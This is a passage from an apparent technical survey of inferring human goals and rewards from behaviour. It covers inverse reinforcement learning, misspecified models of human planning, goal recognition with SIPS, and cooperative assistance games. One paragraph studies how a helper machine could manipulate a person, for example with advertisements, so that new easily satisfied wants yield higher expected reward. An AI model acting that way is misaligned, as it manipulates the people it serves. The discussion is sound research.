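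These arguments show that the true pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the policy. A person's policy is also extremely complex, and the shortest way to describe it might be to describe what the person wants and how they plan. The degenerate pairs, which are built from the policy, would then take slightly longer to describe than the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann's best evidence against this possibility is that nobody has found a simple rule for working out people's biases from their behaviour. They acknowledge that this part of their argument is mostly qualitative.

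The negated pair is a problem even if their conjecture is false. "Choose the highest" and "choose the lowest" are about equally long instructions, and reversing the sign of every reward adds very little length. An observer who favours simpler explanations therefore has almost no reason to conclude that the person wants what they actually want rather than its opposite.

### Which programming language?

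The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could invent a language in which the symbol "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols. For any two languages, the lengths of a pair's shortest descriptions differ by at most a fixed number of symbols, but that number can be arbitrarily large.

Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a language to be *c-reasonable*, meaning that turning any compatible pair into a degenerate or negated one adds at most c to its length. They then prove that the degenerate pairs are at most c longer than the simplest compatible pair. But they choose c by intuition, and what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open question.

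The size of c matters because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each additional bit. A difference of 40 bits would make one pair about a trillion times less likely than another. One reviewer of an earlier draft wrote in the published conference reviews that the result is not very impressive if c is large, and asked for an upper limit on it. The reviewer still thought the central claim was probably true.

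Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length need not penalise the greedy pair. That pair would ordinarily run the policy once for every possible action, but a planning process that can read the reward function's code can detect this case and run the policy just once. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the indifferent pair, which has the simplest possible reward, and limiting only the planning process's complexity still allows the greedy pair. Requiring the reward function and the planning process to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but not a mixture that is indifferent in some states and greedy in others.

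Two explanations of a person's behaviour can make identical predictions, but a machine that maximises the person's reward would act very differently depending on which one it used. In physics, this kind of ambiguity is harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by Armstrong, describes a hypothetical theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could use either theory, even though no evidence could ever favour one over the other.

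### Why more environments do not help

Amin and Singh showed that an observer can reduce ambiguity about rewards by watching someone in several environments, but they assumed that the person acts optimally. Without that assumption, the negated pair predicts the same behaviour as the true pair in every environment. For example, if the city reroutes the tram directly to the Library, the tram trip is worth 10 − 2 = 8 under the true reward and −8 under its negative. A traveller who picks the highest true total and one who picks the lowest negated total now both take the tram.

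*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) considers whether it helps to assume that a person plans in the same way in all similar environments. This assumption rules out explanations that use a different planning process for each environment. It does not rule out the explanation that a person always picks the worst option according to a negated reward, which is just as consistent and predicts the same choices as picking the best option according to the original reward. The observer also needs evidence, or an assumption, that people usually try to get what they want.

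### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had described much the same difficulty in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version because the observer doesn't have to collect data or worry about computing time, but he still considers it wide open.

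Christiano argues that better prediction can't solve this problem. With a perfect model of a person's behaviour, a machine can imitate that person, but to do better it must also identify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Suppose the traveller keeps walking to the Library after the tram has been rerouted. They may enjoy the walk, or they may not have heard about the new route. A model can predict the walk correctly without showing whether the machine should suggest the tram. This is why he calls the model of human error "the main affair".

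Christiano doubts that describing human errors is any easier than describing human behaviour in full. The most principled answer to what the human brain optimises might be reproductive success, which most people don't want a machine to pursue for them. He thinks simple models of error are good enough in narrow domains, such as driving, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

How we separate wants from mistakes also affects what counts as manipulation. Suppose a helper shows the traveller so many advertisements that they start going to the Bakery every day. Perhaps they now want to go there, or perhaps they still want the Library and the advertisements have interfered with their planning. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a machine *overrides* a person's reward function when it puts the person in a situation where their policy leads to high regret. But the machine has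 to choose a planner-reward pair before it can calculate the regret. If it gives even a small probability to the advertisements having changed what the traveller wants, then giving people new wants that are easy to satisfy may have a higher expected reward.

### What people assume about each other

People infer what others want all the time, and they often agree on the answer. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would conclude that the student underestimated the work, not that the student wanted to lose sleep and then miss the deadline.

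Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to human observers too, so people must rely on shared assumptions they could not have learned from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, because they include beliefs about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, will suffice to infer the rest.

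But some assumptions are controversial. A comment on Armstrong's post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning but would prefer not to need it. We might decide that drinking the coffee is a kind of mistake. Another observer could use the same reasoning to decide that avoiding heroin is a mistake, since the person would probably seek more after trying it. Both observers can predict the person's behaviour perfectly, but they disagree about which version of the person's wants a helper should serve.

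### Learning biases when the reward is known

If an observer knows what someone wants in some tasks, it can learn how they plan and use that to infer what they want in other tasks. Suppose we know that a courier wants to deliver a parcel to the Library at the lowest cost, and we see the courier walk there from Home. This rules out a planning process that always picks the worst option. If the courier plans personal trips in the same way, we can use what we learned to infer the courier's goals on those trips.

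Shah and colleagues tested this idea on simulated people in small grid worlds. Some planned optimally, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or were over- or underconfident about the results of their actions. Each type also had a version that chose with Boltzmann noise. In one method, a neural network learned the planning process from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. A second method used no known rewards. It started with a network trained to imitate an optimal planner and adjusted it to fit the behaviour. The table shows how much of the maximum true reward a machine could get by planning with the inferred rewards, averaged over all 12 types of simulated person.

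| What the method assumed or learned about planning | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed optimal planning | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational planning | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned without known rewards, starting from optimal planning | 86.4% |
| Learned without known rewards or an optimal starting point | 2.6% |

In the last row, the method tries to learn rewards and planning together with almost no assumptions. It predicted behaviour better than the version that started from optimal planning. When the walls moved but the rewards stayed the same, it predicted 72.4% of an optimal person's actions, compared with 63.6% for the other version. But its share of the maximum reward was 2.6% for every type of person, which suggests that its inferred rewards hardly depended on the behaviour.

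The neural network also planned imperfectly. For a simulated person who planned optimally, exact planning achieved 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9% for the network that learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning a person's biases, at least until such networks improve.

They did not test the method on real people, who may have different biases in different tasks. It would also be harder to know what real people's rewards are. A researcher can pay someone to deliver a parcel, but has to assume that the person wants the money and isn't also trying to impress the researcher or enjoy the walk. The method therefore still needs a normative assumption, though often a very plausible one.

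### Asking people, or looking inside

People can also say what they want. A traveller who says "I'd have taken the tram if I'd known about the new route" gives the observer useful information, but to treat those words as evidence about wants, the observer has to assume that the traveller is usually sincere and knows their own mind. Speech is also behaviour, and a complete policy includes everything the person would say, so the indifferent pair fits the traveller's words as well as it fits their walking.

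This assumption is much weaker than perfect rationality, and most people already make it. It still needs some detail, since people sometimes change their answers when the questions are reordered. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, note that learning a reward from people's feedback always requires a model of how they form the preferences they express. They studied whether they could influence people to express preferences in a way that better fits the model.

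Information about how a person reaches a decision could also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want to win money and have calculated from the cards that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. The two reward functions are exact opposites but lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it was estimating the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. To do the same with a human brain, we would have to know which activity represents the cards, Bob and winning, and that interpretation would need further assumptions.

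### Why goal recognition seems to escape

Goal recognition often gives sensible answers from a single plan because it makes strong assumptions about both what the person wants and how they plan. It limits the person's possible goals to a list of candidates, and its cost comparison assumes that the person prefers lower-cost plans.

The second assumption in Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method is that β is positive. With β = 1, as before, the Library has a probability of only 0.21 after the tram ride. With β = 0, the person ignores costs, and each destination has a probability of 0.5. With β = −1, the person prefers plans with higher costs, and the Library's probability rises to 0.99. Someone going to the Library would then like the tram because it adds to the cost, while someone going to the Bakery would prefer the much longer route on foot.

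The list of goals matters just as much. Suppose we add the goal of having taken the tram, which resembles the greedy pair's reward for doing whatever the person did. Every plan that achieves this goal includes the tram ride, so the method gives the observation a probability of 1 under that goal, compared with 0.993 for the Bakery. With equal priors, the new goal would narrowly come first. Designers leave such goals off the list because they already have a good idea of why people take trams.

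More realistic models of planning still require these choices. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues infer goals even from failed plans by assuming that people plan a little, act, and then plan again. An observer can then recognise that someone who has reached a dead end may have wanted to go further, but only because the model specifies what kinds of mistakes people make.

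## What happens when the assumed model of human planning is wrong?

Suppose a visitor wants to get from Home to the Library. Their guidebook wrongly says that the tram continues from the Junction to the Library for the same fare, so they board the tram, expecting the trip to cost 2. The tram turns back at the Junction, and the visitor has to walk the rest of the way. The trip costs 5, while the direct walk would have cost 4.

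A goal recogniser that assumes the visitor knows the map gives the Bakery a probability of 0.79 after the tram ride. One that accounted for the guidebook would give it only 0.53, because with β = 1 a misinformed visitor heading for the Library boards the tram with probability 0.88, almost as often as someone going to the Bakery. If the first recogniser then observes the visitor walking on to the Library, it corrects its mistake and gives the Library a probability of 0.99.

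IRL makes a more lasting mistake. Suppose 100 visitors with the same preferences and the same guidebook set out for the Library, and 88 take the tram. The observer knows that β = 1 and that the two walks to the Library cost 4 and 3, and wants to learn the cost t of the tram ride. If the observer assumes that the visitors know the map, the frequencies give

(t + 3) − 4 = ln(12/88) ≈ −2,

so t is about −1. The observer concludes that people enjoy the tram, when in fact the ride costs them 2.

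### Why more data does not help

The 95% range for t after 100 visitors is −1.6 to −0.4. After 10,000 visitors it is −1.06 to −0.94, so the observer has become much more confident in the wrong answer. With n visitors, the average squared error is roughly

9 + 9.5/n.

The first term is the square of the gap between −1 and 2. That gap comes from the guidebook and stays the same however many people the observer watches. The second term comes from chance and shrinks as more people travel. The usual margin of error includes only the second term.

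The observer also can't detect the problem from the fit, because a tram cost of −1 predicts exactly 88 tram rides in 100. Trips to the Bakery could reveal it. With t = −1, only about 3 in 10,000 travellers to the Bakery should walk the whole way, but about 67 actually would. The observer would then know that some assumption was wrong, but not which one.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer can't infer how people plan from their behaviour alone, so the observer has to assume a model of human planning. Since no simple model is exactly right, it matters which errors are harmless.

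### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate answer this question exactly for three standard models. They imagine an observer who knows a person's policy perfectly but is wrong about how the person's reward function produces it. The observer picks any reward function that would produce this policy under the assumed model. The error is harmless if every reward function the observer could pick is good enough.

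An inferred reward can be "good enough" by either of two standards. It meets the weaker one if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stricter one if it also ranks all other policies in the same order.

| Model the observer assumes | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The person is perfectly optimal | None | None |
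| The person is Boltzmann-rational in each action | Any in which the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong β |
| The person maximises reward plus an entropy bonus | A wrong weight on the bonus, and others with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on the bonus |

The Boltzmann model is robust to many errors under the weaker standard because it assumes that the most frequent action in each state is the best one. Suppose a traveller picks the best route nine times in ten, however bad the alternative is. The observer will still recommend the right routes, but it will infer that taking the tram to the Library and walking to the Bakery are equally bad mistakes, although the first adds 1 to the cost and the second adds 5. The model fails even the weaker standard with the misinformed visitors, because they usually take the worse route.

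All three models fail both tests if the observer has the wrong discount factor or the wrong dynamics. Even a small error in either can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate measure the error in the reward with a distance between reward functions that runs from 0, when both functions rank all policies identically, to 1. They prove that the observer can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they describe as very large, no matter how small the error in the discount factor or the dynamics is.

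Potential shaping helps explain why. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.90 and the true value is 0.91. Under the assumed value, the observer can add 900 to the reward for boarding the tram and subtract 1,000 from every step out of the Junction, since 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0. At the true value, the same changes add up to

900 − 0.91 × 1,000 = −10.

This reward now rates the tram so low that a machine using it would avoid the tram even on the way to the Bakery. Wrong assumptions about the dynamics cause the same problem. If the tram breaks down 10% of the time, rewards of 98 when it runs and −902 when it breaks down average −2, the true reward for the ride. If it actually breaks down 11% of the time, they average −12.

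These examples depend on enormous rewards that almost cancel out. An observer with good reason to rule out such rewards could limit the damage, but the demonstrations alone do not rule them out.

Skalse and Abate also consider an observer whose model is right except that the person's policy always differs slightly from what it predicts. They prove that no continuous model, including the Boltzmann and entropy-regularised models, guarantees a good answer here. For example, a traveller with β = 1 who finds the walk better by 0.01 walks 50.25% of the time, and one who finds the tram route better by 0.01 walks 49.75%, so a tiny error in the policy can reverse the inferred preference. The proof depends on people who are nearly indifferent, and Skalse and Abate suggest that it would be natural to exclude them.

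### When a small error in the model stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by making stronger assumptions. They assume the data would identify the reward if the observer had the right model, and ask how far a wrong model can shift the estimate.

Hong and colleagues' first result is still negative. When actions are continuous, for any dataset there is a possible person whose behaviour is almost exactly what the observer's model predicts, but whose reward the observer gets badly wrong. In their example, the person picks a number between 0 and 1. The model is correct unless the person's reward parameter is below 0.001, in which case the person is strongly attracted to a tiny interval containing the number the observer saw. That number is therefore evidence that the parameter is below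 0.001, but the observer misses it completely. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because someone has to design the bias around the observed data.

Their second result excludes these sudden jumps. It requires that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action more attractive again. Then

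average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true and assumed policies.

The divergence here is the KL divergence, averaged over the states the person visits. Halving it halves the bound.

In the map example, if only one visitor in 100 had the faulty guidebook, about 27.5% of trips would be by tram instead of 26.9%. An observer who ignored the guidebook would estimate the cost of the tram ride at 1.97 instead of 2. When everyone has the guidebook, the theorem guarantees little, because the model predicts that 27% of trips will be by tram and the true figure is 88%.

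Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence caused by two biases, false beliefs about the dynamics and short-sighted discounting. Both bounds grow in proportion to the size of the bias, but they are loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound for false beliefs is 400 times the largest error in the transition probabilities.

This seems to contradict Skalse and Abate, who found that even a tiny error in the discount factor can be disastrous. The results differ because Hong and colleagues rule out ambiguity by assumption, so the observer can't add and subtract huge rewards that appear to cancel. Their reassuring result therefore applies best when a few features describe the reward and the demonstrations are varied enough to identify their weights.

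Tests of the theory used small grid worlds and Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. In each test the observer had to infer a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. The simulated players had biases, such as underestimating how often they would slip or how much power they needed. Smaller errors in the observer's model of the player consistently went with smaller errors in the inferred number.

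They also collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players, then gradually changed the observer's model from near-optimal play to this policy. As the model became more like the players, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate. This result is encouraging, but the case is easy because inferring a single unknown number involves few of the ambiguities that concern Skalse and Abate.

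### Mistakes that reveal more than good choices

An observer who knows about the guidebook can learn something from the visitors that well-informed travellers would not reveal. The visitors choose as if the tram already ran to the Library, so the observer learns as much by comparing them with well-informed travellers as by rerouting the tram.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found in simulations that imperfect planning often makes a person's reward function easier to infer. They changed the equation that an optimal planner uses to produce eight kinds of imperfect planner, including ones that were noisy, short-sighted, overoptimistic or too sensitive to losses. They then measured how much probability an observer with the correct model of the planner gave to the true reward function, out of 64 possibilities. In 20 randomly generated environments, every kind of imperfection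 except oversensitivity to losses had at least one setting that made inference more accurate than it was with a fully rational planner.

In a driving simulation, a driver merges into traffic while an observer tries to infer which of four reward functions the driver has. The functions differ in how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four, so the observer learns almost nothing and typically gives the true function a probability of 0.25, the same as a blind guess. A driver who plans only three steps ahead drives off the road to overtake if they care enough about speed, so the observer learns more and typically gives the true function a probability of 0.50.

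These gains depend on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues' observer wrongly treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions were often worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. For instance, a short-sighted person may go for a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. An observer who assumes the person compared the two will conclude that they don't value the larger reward much more.

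The observer often only needed to assume the right kind of bias. If it assumed that a short-sighted person was short-sighted, but got the amount or the exact form wrong, it still did much better than if it assumed Boltzmann noise. However, each simulated person had only one bias, whereas real people have several, and some depart from the best route in order to teach.

### Doing without a model of mistakes

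An observer may be able to say how bad a person's choices are without knowing what causes them. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, build a method on this idea. Each demonstrator comes with a declared limit ε on how far their return falls below the best possible return. The observer keeps every reward function that satisfies

best possible return − demonstrator's return ≤ ε

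for every demonstrator. These conditions are linear, like Ng and Russell's inequalities, and the method makes no assumption about how often people make mistakes or why.

Suppose walking all the way to the Library costs 4, while the tram route costs t for the tram plus 3 for a shorter walk. One traveller always takes the tram, and the observer knows that this route costs at most 1 more than the best one. Then t + 3 ≤ 4 + 1, so the tram costs at most 2. A second traveller always walks, which the observer knows costs at most 0.5 more than the best route. Then 4 ≤ t + 3 + 0.5, so the tram costs at least 0.5. The observer has found a range that contains the tram's true cost of 2 without assuming that either traveller was optimal.

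But if the observer had declared the first traveller to be within 0.5 of the best, the upper limit for t would have been 1.5, which excludes the true value. Kim and colleagues' guarantees depend on the declared limits being valid. In practice, someone has to know how good the demonstrators are before knowing their reward function.

When the limits are valid, each new demonstrator can only narrow the set of reward functions. Kim and colleagues prove that this set approaches the one an optimal demonstrator would have given if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal and their limits are small. The set can also converge this way when no demonstrator is near-optimal, provided that the demonstrators cover enough different situations and their limits are tight enough to exclude the wrong rewards. Kim and colleagues also construct cases where maximum-entropy IRL and a method based on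 ranking the demonstrators keep a fixed error, while the error of their own method can be made as small as desired.

The method still can't rule out indifference, so Kim and colleagues need further rules for choosing a useful reward function. They report that experiments in grid worlds and in fine-tuning language models support the theory.

### Following someone who plans a little at a time

One plan rarely contains enough evidence to learn a person's biases, so a goal recogniser needs a good model of mistakes from the start. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume that people make mistakes because planning takes effort. Their simulated person behaves as follows:

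1. The person has a goal and starts to search for a plan, with a random limit on how many states they will consider.
2. They search mainly through promising states, choosing each with probability proportional to exp(−f/noise), where f is the cost so far plus a rough estimate of the remaining cost.
3. When they reach the goal or the limit, they stop searching and follow the plan they have, which may lead only part of the way.
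4. When that plan runs out, or something unexpected happens, they plan again from where they are.

The second step uses the Boltzmann formula, but the formula now describes noise in thinking instead of acting. A person who has formed a bad plan will follow it consistently for several steps.

The observer uses an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) to work backwards from the actions. It keeps a collection of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and the partial plan that the person may be following:

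1. SIPS draws the initial goals from the prior. In the main tests it used ten hypotheses for each goal.
2. At each new step, it checks whether each hypothesis already includes a planned action. If not, it runs the simulated person's planner to extend the plan.
3. It gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted what the person did, and less to the others.
4. When a few hypotheses have most of the weight, it copies the likely ones and drops the unlikely ones. It can also propose new goals, or revise a plan from about the point where it stopped matching the person's actions.
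5. The probability of a goal is its share of the total weight.

SIPS saves time by extending a plan only when the person's actions have reached the end of the part already planned, so it doesn't need a complete policy for every goal in advance.

### How SIPS reads a failed plan

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate this with a maze that contains three coloured gems, some behind locked doors. Each key opens only one door. In one example, the person wants the blue gem, which is behind two doors. They pick up one key, walk past the door to the red gem and open the first door on the way to the blue one. They should have collected two other keys first, and now they can't reach the blue gem.

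Once the person has wasted the key, no plan that includes the observed actions reaches the blue gem, so Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method treats that goal as impossible. SIPS stops favouring the red gem when the person walks past its door, and infers that the goal is the blue gem when they open the first door, because someone who plans only a few steps ahead might well waste the key this way.

SIPS also interprets backtracking differently from a Boltzmann model. In another example, the person starts towards the blue gem and then goes back for a second key. A Boltzmann model treats the return as plausible noise and still gives the yellow gem a high probability. SIPS treats it as evidence that the person has made a new plan that needs the key, and shifts probability to the blue gem.

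### Accuracy and speed

The main comparison was with Bayesian IRL, which computed a Boltzmann-rational policy for each goal. The larger problems have too many states to examine completely, so one version sampled states at random. Another saw all the test runs in advance and concentrated on the states in them, which gave it an unfair advantage. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of a run, and the average computing time per step.

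| Problem | SIPS | Bayesian IRL, random states | Bayesian IRL, runs seen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 3 goals | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Maze with gems, 3 goals | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7 s |
| Blocks that spell words, 5 goals | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Attacks on computer servers, 20 goals | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6 s |

In the maze and the server problem, Bayesian IRL with random states did no better than guessing, because it had not finished computing useful policies. In the taxi problem, which has only 125 states, it did finish and was more accurate than SIPS. The main advantage of SIPS is therefore that it can handle large problems without knowing the runs beforehand.

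The test also favoured SIPS because the imperfect runs came from the same model of planning that SIPS assumes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore tested it on runs from other simulated planners and from five people, who each provided 30 runs. On the human runs, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time with the blocks. It did worst, at 43%, when a simulated planner used a very crude estimate of the distance to the goal.

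SIPS still needs a finite list of goals, and its simulated person knows how the environment works. It would therefore have no specific way to account for the guidebook, though replanning would explain what the visitor does after getting off the tram.

### How people judge other people's mistakes

People also infer goals from failed plans, so their judgements offer another way to test these models. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extended the SIPS model to include two more kinds of mistake. A person may temporarily confuse their goal with a similar one, or carry out an action they did not intend.

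The first experiment used the answers of 18 people who watched 16 animated runs through the maze. The animations paused at several points, and the viewers chose the gem or gems they thought the character most likely wanted. They earned more money for giving the true goal a higher probability.

In one run, the character used its only key on the first of two doors to the red gem and got stuck. Viewers recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that the character would never reach it. The extended model made the same inference, but the Boltzmann model lowered the probability of the red gem and favoured the yellow one, the only gem the character could now reach without a key.

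Across all 16 runs, the extended model's correlation with the average human judgement was 0.87, higher than any of the alternatives. The extended model did slightly worse than the Boltzmann model on runs where the character took only a few wrong steps. Alanqary and colleagues had chosen each model's settings to match these same human judgements, but the extended model kept its advantage under most other settings.

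The second experiment used lettered blocks and 27 viewers. In one run, the character meant to spell "pear" but stacked the blocks as "paer". Viewers identified the word as soon as all four letters were in the tower, and stayed confident while the character corrected the spelling. The misspelling is hard to explain with a recogniser that allows only for poor planning, because the character wanted "pear" but carefully built something else. The extended model can treat it as a temporary mistake about the goal.

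These results show that the model resembles people's intuitions about mistakes, which is useful for a machine that must predict what people will think of its help. They are weaker evidence that the model describes how people plan, because the researchers designed the runs to show particular kinds of mistake.

### When the observer's own map is incomplete

The observer's own description of the available actions may also be wrong. Pereira (2020), in *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*, points out that most goal recognisers assume this description is complete and correct, which is unrealistic when someone has learned it from data or doesn't know all the rules.

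His first approach lets the designer mark some preconditions and effects as possible instead of certain. For example, an observer might know that the tram goes to the Junction but not whether passengers need a ticket from a machine. With ten such unknowns, there are 1,024 possible versions of the environment. Pereira extends landmark recognition to also consider facts that may be necessary, which avoids running a planner on each version. He tested this by deleting information from standard problems and marking what was missing as possible. At most levels of incompleteness, the extended method was fast and accurate compared with the original landmark method.

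Pereira's second approach is for continuous movement, where nobody has written down exactly how each action changes the state. A neural network learns to predict these changes from past observations, and the recogniser uses its predictions in place of the true dynamics. He adapted cost-based recognition to this setting to study how the network's prediction errors affect the inferred goal.

Both approaches deal with what the observer doesn't know about the environment. An observer with a perfect map would still misread the visitor's tram ride, because predicting the visitor's actions requires the guidebook's map.

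## What changes when the person can teach?

In the methods described so far, the person acts alone while a machine observes. But someone who wants a machine's help has a reason to make their wishes easy to infer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that making coffee efficiently is an inefficient way to teach a robot to make it. A good teacher might also explain the steps, show where the spare coffee is, and let the robot try, even if its first attempts fail. Standard IRL can't account for such lessons because it treats every action as an efficient attempt to get the task done.

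Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) instead makes the person and the machine partners in a game, which later papers usually call an assistance game.

### The rules of the game

An assistance game extends an MDP to two players. It has

- states, which both players see;
- a set of actions for each player, and dynamics that depend on both players' actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, of which only the person knows the true one, θ;
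- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) at each step, which depends on the state, the person's action a_H, the machine's action a_R and θ, and which both players receive;
- prior probabilities for the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor.

At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. The parameter θ might be a recipe, a destination or a list of feature weights, and it stays the same throughout the game.

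Under these rules, the machine's objective is the person's reward, and it is fixed from the start. Learning about θ, for example that the person wants coffee, changes only the machine's beliefs about how to achieve that objective and does not make it want coffee for itself. The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach and the machine a reason to learn, although the rules require neither. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) cites work in which neural networks trained on such a game developed ways to share information, seek it and answer questions.

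To find the best pair of policies, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the machine an action and the person a rule, such as "add tomatoes if you want soup, and bread if you want a sandwich". The coordinator then learns something about θ from the person's action. This turns the game into a partially observable MDP with one decision-maker and a hidden state that combines the ordinary state with θ. Therefore, some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the machine's belief about θ, not on the rest of the history.

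The coordinator is a mathematical device. A real person has not agreed on a plan with the machine, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that designers cannot program the person to follow one.

### Paperclips and staples

A two-turn game shows why efficient behaviour may be a poor lesson. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The machine initially considers all values of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The machine sees this choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

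If the person ignores the machine, as IRL assumes, they make two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. After seeing two staples, the machine believes θ lies between 0 and 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it should then act as if θ were its average under that belief, 0.25. Ninety staples are then worth 90 × 0.75 = 67.5, compared with 50 for the mixed batch, so it makes staples. After seeing one of each, it believes θ = 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

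Now suppose that θ = 0.49, so the person prefers staples very slightly.

| The person makes | Value | The machine makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from the machine's better choice.

The same comparison works for any θ. Two staples lead to a total of 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ), two paperclips lead to 92θ, and one of each always leads to 51. The person should therefore make one of each when

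92(1 − θ) ≤ 51 and 92θ ≤ 51,

which means when θ lies between 41/92 ≈ 0.446 and 51/92 ≈ 0.554.

A machine that knows the person is teaching has no reason to change its responses. If the person makes one paperclip and one staple, the machine now believes that θ is in the interval where a teacher would make one of each. The average is still 0.5, so it still makes 50 of each. If the person makes two staples, the machine is even more confident that staples are the right choice. Each player's policy is therefore the best response to the other's.

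The example proves that in some games, acting optimally in isolation is not the best demonstration, even for a machine that expects exactly that behaviour. It doesn't show that the difference is usually large. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.27, since few people are so close to indifferent. But the total would reach only 69.28 if the machine knew θ from the start, so teaching removes almost all of the loss caused by the machine not knowing θ.

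### Demonstrations that cover more ground

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task. A simulated person steers a robot around a grid for half the available time. The robot then starts from a random place and must collect reward by itself. The reward is a weighted sum of features that measure how close the robot is to known points, and the robot infers the weights with maximum-entropy IRL.

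An expert demonstration goes straight to the place with the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns little about anywhere else. To produce a more instructive path, the simulated teacher calculates which average feature counts the robot would expect from someone with the true weights. It then chooses the path with the highest value of

reward along the path − η × (distance between the path's feature counts and the expected ones)².

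The constant η sets how much reward the teacher will give up to communicate better. In one example with two areas of high reward, the instructive path visited both, and the robot inferred a much more accurate map of the rewards.

The experiment used 500 randomly chosen sets of weights, with either 3 or 10 features. Instructive demonstrations beat expert ones on all three measures: the reward the robot lost, the error in the weights and the error in the predicted paths. The advantage on the last two measures was larger with 3 features, probably because there was less to teach. But the simulated teacher knew exactly which algorithm the robot used, which few real users would.

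A follow-up experiment varied how rational the robot assumed the teacher to be. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed a middle level of rationality. A robot that assumes the teacher behaves randomly learns nothing from any path. If it assumes perfect behaviour, the same path can be optimal under many different rewards, so the teacher cannot show the robot which one is right.

### The machine's part in the lesson

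The machine can also act in ways that make the person's behaviour more informative. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) describes a person who walks through a maze to a target while a machine unlocks doors without knowing where the target is. At the start of each episode, the machine commits to a policy, which the person sees before choosing a route. The doors the machine opens determine which routes the person will choose between.

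Like Amin and Singh's observer, the machine learns by changing the environment. But it has to help the person while it learns, so a very informative set of doors may be a bad choice if it sends the person on a long detour. Kleine Büning and colleagues show that the machine can learn the reward efficiently when its policy has a large enough effect on the dynamics. In their simulations, it learned the reward much better than standard IRL did.

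### When the only unknown is a goal

If θ is just a goal, such as being at the Library, the assistance game is close to goal recognition. Fern and colleagues had already studied this case in *A decision-theoretic model of assistance* (2014). In their *hidden-goal MDP*, the goal is a part of the state that the helper can't see. The person is part of the environment, and the model specifies in advance how they behave for each goal. In CIRL, the person is a second decision-maker who takes the helper's response into account.

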